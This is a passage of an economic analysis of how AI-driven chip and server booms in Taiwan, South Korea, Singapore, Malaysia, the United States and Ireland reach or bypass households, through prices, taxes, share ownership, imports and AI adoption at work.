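The opening claim is true if exposure means selling AI hardware. Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's AI servers, according to Storey, an analyst at the consultancy Dragoman, and AI hardware accounts for about 80% of its exports. But a country can also be exposed by hosting data centres, paying for them or using AI at work, and the money then takes other routes.

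### What the seller gains, the buyer pays

Most countries buy chips rather than sell them. In the example of chips and haircuts, the doubled chip price brought the seller an extra $1,000 of oil for the same 100 chips. The oil exporter gave up that oil, so the two countries together were no richer. If the chip maker had instead sold 200 chips at the old price, both countries could have gained.

South Korea's boom comes mostly from higher prices, and its trading gain of 75.1 trillion won (more than $50 billion) in the third quarter came largely out of other countries' incomes. Taiwan's boom comes mostly from extra output, so it is easier for the world to share.

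American buyers are already paying more for computers and related equipment, whose prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter (Baker, 2026, *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*). Computers and chips make up about 16% of US goods imports (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026, *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*). If their import prices rose at the same rate for a year, the US bill for imported goods would grow by about 2%. A bank that pays double for memory may still come out ahead by using AI, but South Korea's export figures don't measure that gain.

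### Scarce products

A seller can charge high prices only while buyers lack alternatives. Three companies are in that position in advanced chips and memory, and other countries can't copy it, because a product that many countries make is no longer scarce. Southeast Asia's position in the supply chain is more typical. Danny Quah, a Singapore economist quoted in *The AI boom is lifting economies across Asia* (Ang, 2026), calls the region's chips and data-centre services "commodifiable", meaning that rivals can easily offer the same thing.

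Countries that assemble goods can still grow quickly. Fiori and colleagues at the US Federal Reserve used American data from 1993 to 2019 to identify technology shocks that made machinery permanently cheaper relative to consumer goods, as earlier waves of better computers did. They estimated how much other countries' GDP changed within a year of each shock. Taiwan and South Korea gained more than their total trade with the United States would predict, while Canada gained less despite its close US ties. Mexico, which assembles parts and finished goods, gained about as much as the two chip makers.

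That finding rests on many shocks over 27 years, which makes it a better basis for projection than a single boom. But it concerns total GDP, so a Mexican server plant's own output would produce the result even if nobody outside the plant gained. A plant with thin margins also has little profit to tax or share with its staff.

A company with a scarce position in the AI supply chain may still do most of its manufacturing abroad. Foxconn is one of the Taiwanese companies that gain most from AI servers, but roughly 65% of its manufacturing is in China, according to *‘We do not believe this is a bubble’* (Chan, 2026).

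### Who has a claim on the profit

If a chip boom raises a company's profit by 100, the amount that belongs to the country depends on the tax rate and on who owns the shares. The table uses standard tax rates before credits and rough ownership figures for each company. The Irish column assumes that foreigners own the whole plant.

| Out of 100 of extra profit | South Korean memory maker | TSMC | Foreign-owned plant in Ireland |
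|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on profit | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Owners in the country | 37.5 | 24 | 0 |
| Owners abroad | 37.5 | 56 | 85 |

All three plants add the same amount to GDP, but South Koreans have a claim on 62.5 of the 100, people in Taiwan on 44 and people in Ireland on 15.

Pay differs between countries as much as tax does. SK hynix's staff receive a tenth of operating profit because their union negotiated it in 2025, and a company without such an agreement could have kept the money. South Korea's pay gap between exporters' workers and others is also older than the AI boom. The online newspaper Asia Times reported that manufacturing pay rose by 82.9% from 2011 to 2024, while pay across the workforce rose by 64.4%.

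Whether South Korea's results apply to another country depends partly on that country's welfare system, because so much of South Korea's windfall goes to the treasury. A government that already pays generous pensions and child benefits can raise them within months, but one without such programmes has to create them first.

### Two cases and one boom

If the forecast for 2026 holds, Taiwan's GDP will have grown by about 11% a year over 2025 and 2026, and household consumption by about 3%. This is enough to reject the claim that fast AI-driven growth always reaches households quickly, but not to show that it never reaches them. About three years is also a short time in which to observe effects that depend on new plants and public spending.

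Early figures have already misled people. Free Malaysia Today's *Asia’s AI chip boom could spark regional economic renaissance* (2026) argued in June that the gains were spreading. In the spring, retail sales were growing by 6 to 8% in Taiwan and 4% in South Korea, compared with ten-year averages of 2.1% and 1.4%. By the third quarter, South Korean consumption was falling. The autumn figures may prove just as misleading.

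No country went through the same years without the AI boom, and a war, American tariffs and Chinese competition arrived at about the same time. Studying more Asian exporters helps less than it seems to, because most of them ultimately sell to the same few American companies.

Comparing Taiwan and South Korea can partly test what affects spillover. If the type of product matters, for example, Taiwan should see more spillover, because making more servers brings suppliers more orders, while a higher memory price does not.

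| | Taiwan | South Korea | Where spillover should be larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Processors and servers, mostly more output | Memory, mostly higher prices | Taiwan |
| Largest firms | TSMC is over 40% of the main share index | Two firms made 81% of the rise in listed profits | No clear difference |
| Suppliers | Design, production, packaging and testing at home | Domestic firms supply 40.8% of chip makers' inputs | Taiwan |
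| Currency | Weaker | Stronger since the summer | Taiwan for exporters, South Korea for shoppers |
| Household debt | Credit stayed plentiful | Interest rates rose from 2.50% to 3.25% | Taiwan |

The result fits this pattern, with consumption growing by about 3% a year in Taiwan over the two years and by less than 2% in South Korea. But the differences in product, suppliers and debt all favor faster consumption growth in Taiwan, so one comparison can't show which of them mattered. Taiwan's cash payments make the cause even harder to identify.

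Firm size probably explains less than people assume. Taiwan is known as an economy of small companies, but TSMC's weight in its share index, as reported by The Star, shows that the gains are concentrated there too.

Household debt is also a weaker explanation than it looks. Asia Times lists it among the problems that the AI boom hides in South Korea, but Taiwanese households also borrow heavily to buy homes. South Korea's rise in interest rates is a clearer difference.

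The currencies behaved differently even though savers in both countries sent money abroad. Financial News (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs found South Koreans put much of their surplus into foreign shares, while Taiwanese money tends to accumulate in foreign-currency deposits. Both habits hold the currency down and keep money away from local shops.

The patterns that Taiwan and South Korea share despite these differences are more likely to apply to other countries. In both, companies kept most of the profit, consumption trailed far behind national income, and restaurants did badly. Finding the same patterns in a third country would strengthen the case, provided that it hadn't also had the other shocks that these two shared.

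### Malaysia and Singapore

Singapore is close to being that third country. It makes chips and precision equipment and trades in the region's electronics. GDP was 6.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and wholesale trade, manufacturing and finance led the growth, as they did in Taiwan. The retail and restaurant sectors shrank, partly because residents spent more abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore upgrades GDP forecast to around 6% for 2026* (2026). Taiwanese households' spending also grew much faster abroad than at home.

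Singapore's central bank expects technology to account for most of the country's growth in 2026, up from about half in 2025, according to Business Today's *AI Boom To Keep Singapore Economy Firm Despite Oil And Tariff Risks* (2026). The bank's head, Chia Der Jiun, expects most other sectors to grow at close to their usual pace, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore’s financial sector grew 4.3% in 2025* (2026). That would mean the boom is neither helping nor harming those sectors much, unless it is offsetting damage from the war. Chia thinks broader gains could follow if the investment boom lasts and productivity improves across the economy. Singapore's figures are only a partly independent check, because the country shares Taiwan's customers and its exposure to the war.

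Malaysia assembles, tests and packages chips, and it hosts data centres. Its economy grew by 5.5% in the third quarter. Non-residential building rose by 16.7%, compared with 4.32% for Taiwan's whole construction industry, and Malaysia's statistics department credited data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Data centre boom powers Malaysia's Q3 GDP to 5.5% expansion, DOSM says* (2026). Hosting data centres brings spillover early by giving work to local builders, but that work ends when the buildings are finished.

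Malaysia's exports of domestically made electrical and electronic goods rose by 66.9% in value, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia’s GDP expands 5.5% on tech boom, even as wage gains lag* (2026). Real output of electrical, electronic and optical products rose by only 16.5%. Part of the difference is probably the higher price of chips that pass through Malaysian plants. An assembler that passes on higher memory prices raises the value of exports but not the country's income, like the Taiwanese firm in the hypothetical server breakdown.

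Malaysian households look better off than those in Taiwan or South Korea by one measure, since they spent 10.4% more at restaurants and hotels. Because consumption makes up 60.6% of Malaysia's GDP, its 4.3% rise supplied nearly half of the country's growth, compared with about a sixth in Taiwan.

Not all of this is due to AI. Malaysia's economy grew by 4.8% in the first nine months of 2025 and by 5.6% in the same months of 2026, so the boom may have added less than a percentage point to growth, unless growth would otherwise have slowed. Wages have been weak since before the boom, and AMRO (2026) counts them among the country's structural problems. Ramkishen Rajan, another Singapore economist quoted by Ang, says data centres bring lasting benefits only if local suppliers and skills develop and domestic firms can use the computers.

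### The United States pays for the boom

The United States is the largest buyer of AI hardware and home to Nvidia and the five companies that pay for most data centres. As with TSMC's Dutch machines, each server these companies buy from Taiwan raises investment and imports by the same amount, so American GDP is unchanged. Fiori and colleagues estimate that the country imports about 90% of its high-tech equipment. AI-related products made up 23% of all US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

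*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, adds up the growth from software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracts net imports of computers and parts, scaled down because households buy some of them. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026), written for the bank ING, makes a similar calculation but compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.

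| AI investment's contribution to US growth | Before imports | After imports |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 (Soto and colleagues) | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
| Q1 2026 (Soto and colleagues) | about 1.18 points | 0.73 points |
| Year to Q2 2026 (Knightley) | 44% of growth | 36% of growth |

The first-quarter contribution was about a third of total growth, which was 2.1% at an annual rate. The fourth-quarter figure shows how quickly a surge in imports can offset most of the effect.

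Estimates of how much AI investment contributed to US growth in 2025 vary widely. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of the year, a figure that does not subtract imports. Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, put AI investment's contribution for the whole year at "basically zero", according to Gizmodo's *AI added basically zero to US economic growth last year* (2026). The analyst Joseph Politano estimated that it contributed 0.2 percentage points of the year's 2.2% growth, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI boosted US economy by basically zero in 2025*.

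In the third quarter of 2026, AI-related investment and imports had roughly equal and opposite effects on US growth, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). Analysts at the firm Euler estimate that these imports subtracted about 1.5 percentage points from growth, in a quarter when the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3%. The next quarter may look different, because companies were hurrying to import before a tariff took effect on 4 December, according to Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026).

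Subtracting imports removes goods that Americans didn't make, but it doesn't show how fast the economy would have grown without AI. It can also remove American income. In the hypothetical example, the whole server counts as an import, although $45 of the $100 went to an American chip designer.

Share ownership has a larger effect in the United States than the chip countries would suggest. Knightley assumes that Americans spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, close to the BOK's estimate of 1.3 won per 100 for South Koreans. But American households' financial assets have grown by $33 trillion since late 2022, so he estimates extra spending worth about 0.44% of GDP. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* reports another estimate, which attributes about half of 2025's consumption growth to rising wealth. The gains favour the rich, since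 the top fifth of households by income hold 72% of the wealth.

The other effect is competition for builders. Baker reports that businesses in several parts of the country can't find construction workers, and that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since early 2025. Deportations have also reduced the supply of workers, and high interest rates have hurt housing. Still, this looks more like Corden and Neary's resource movement effect than anything in Taiwan or South Korea, because building data centres draws in far more workers than a rise in memory prices does. Dutch disease may therefore be a greater risk for countries that host data centres than for those that make the chips.

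### Ireland

Ireland's economy has been lopsided for much longer than three years. Foreign companies, mostly American, make drugs and run technology businesses there, and the national accounts report their output separately from that of domestic firms. The figures for 2025 come from *GDP grew by 8.0% in 2025 driven by multinational-dominated sectors*, published by Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO).

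| Ireland, real growth in 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Sectors dominated by multinationals | 14.5% |
| Domestic sectors | 2.2% |
| GDP | 8.0% |
| Modified national income (GNI*) | 4.7% |
| Household consumption | 2.6% |

GNI* is a measure of national income that leaves out several items foreign companies inflate, such as the depreciation of patents they hold in Ireland. Even without these exclusions, gross national income was only about €432 billion in 2025, compared with GDP of about €607 billion, according to the CSO. Foreigners therefore received, on balance, 29% of what Ireland produced.

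South Korea and Taiwan have no such gap because their own companies made most of the profit. Both would look more like Ireland if those companies paid out what they have saved, since foreign shareholders would get a large part of it.

Irish GDP is also a poor guide to downturns in the domestic economy. It fell by 12.1% in the first quarter of 2026, apparently because exports of one company's weight-loss drug ingredient dropped back after a surge. Domestic firms produced 1.4% more that quarter than a year earlier, according to McNamara (2026), in *Irish GDP reveals more about the global economy than Ireland*. GDP then grew by 10.2% in the second quarter, according to the Irish Examiner's *Domestic economy grows 3.1% in first six months of the year* (2026).

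Medicines accounted for much of Ireland's growth in 2025, so concentrated profit is not unique to AI. It appears wherever a few companies sell products that rivals can't easily match. Ireland also shows that a wide gap between multinationals and domestic firms can last. But this doesn't prove that spillover is absent, because domestic firms might have grown more slowly than 2.2% without the multinationals' wages and taxes. McNamara stresses in *Multinational investment a roaring success but Ireland needs stronger domestic performance* how much of the tax base now depends on a few of these companies.

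### Using AI at work

The figures from Taiwan and South Korea show how money moves after one industry earns it. For most countries, the main question is whether AI helps workers such as accountants and nurses get more done, and these figures can't answer it.

In experiments, researchers give an AI tool to some workers and not to others, ideally at random, and compare their output. This provides the control group that a national boom lacks. Soto and colleagues report that such experiments consistently find gains, but that these gains don't yet show up clearly in national productivity. They found that productivity grew faster in the American industries most exposed to AI, but it had also grown faster in those industries before the technology spread.

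One reason is that a task is only part of a job. If a programmer spends a third of the day writing code and AI doubles the speed of that part, the day's work takes a sixth less time. The firm gains less if the code then waits for someone to check it. Many firms that have adopted AI also still use it only in limited ways.

Singapore has evidence on both kinds of exposure. In September 2026, members of parliament asked whether AI-driven growth was reaching workers and local firms. Minister Tan See Leng credited near-term growth to demand for hardware and said longer-term growth depended on firms adopting AI. About three in ten firms had adopted it, and seven in ten of those reported better worker productivity, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Impact of global AI capital expenditure* (2026).

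*Revenue, employment improve with business AI use* (2026) reports a study by Sarah Liu, an economist at Singapore's media and technology regulator, of firms' results after they adopted AI. A year after adoption, revenue was 16% higher and employment 8% higher. Workers aged 35 to 44 and those earning S$7,000 to S$10,000 a month gained most. There was no statistically significant rise in productivity or profit in the first four years.

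Liu identified AI users from job advertisements, which picked out 8% of companies, far fewer than the minister's figure of three in ten. Companies that advertise for AI specialists are often expanding anyway, so some of the growth may have other causes. A wholesaler whose revenue rises 24% may also be taking customers from a rival, in which case the country gains much less than the firm. The data end in 2024, before AI agents became common.

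Gains from using AI would also spread differently. By Hulten's formula, GDP would rise by about 1% if AI let industries with sales equal to half of GDP produce 2% more from the same inputs. This would not require foreign buyers to pay more, and competition could lead firms to pass much of the gain to customers through lower prices.

Taiwan and South Korea may eventually gain this way too. Leif Eskesen, chief economist at the brokerage CLSA, expects both to do well because they export hardware and are relatively ready to adopt AI, according to *How Korea can turn its chip boom into lasting strength* (Lee, 2026). If they do gain, their figures will be harder to interpret, because a hospital in Seoul can treat more patients either by being better run or by receiving more public money.

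### Which findings travel

The results on import content are the ones that can best be projected to other countries, because import content depends on what a country makes, and a government can look it up in its own input–output table before a boom begins. A country that hosts data centres should expect to keep the building work, but most of the spending on computers, which can be as much as three-quarters of the cost, is likely to go abroad.

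The finding that profit is concentrated extends to countries whose companies own something scarce, which need not be a chip, as Ireland shows. In a country that assembles other companies' designs, the profit appears in other companies' accounts. Where firms mainly use AI, the gains could go to the sellers of AI, to the firms or to their customers, depending on how hard the sellers compete.

Some delay is likely almost everywhere, though its length and cause will differ. In South Korea, the money reaches the rest of the economy as taxes fall due and companies pay dividends and build new plants. Firms that adopt AI first need new software, training and ways of working. For them, Liu's finding of no clear productivity gain over four years is a better guide than the BOK's forecast of a recovery in 2027.

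The size of the spillover can't be projected to other countries. Households' 7% share of the windfall reflects South Korean tax law, two companies' bonuses and a year of extreme memory prices. Countries that pay those prices can't get the same gain in national income from them. Taiwan has avoided a strong currency because of its savers and perhaps its central bank, so another exporter can't count on doing the same.

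The 13% growth rate is the result least likely to be repeated in other countries, because manufacturing is about 35% of Taiwan's GDP and grew by more than a fifth in a year. If electronics were 2% of a country's GDP and grew just as fast, the boom would add less than half a percentage point to GDP growth.
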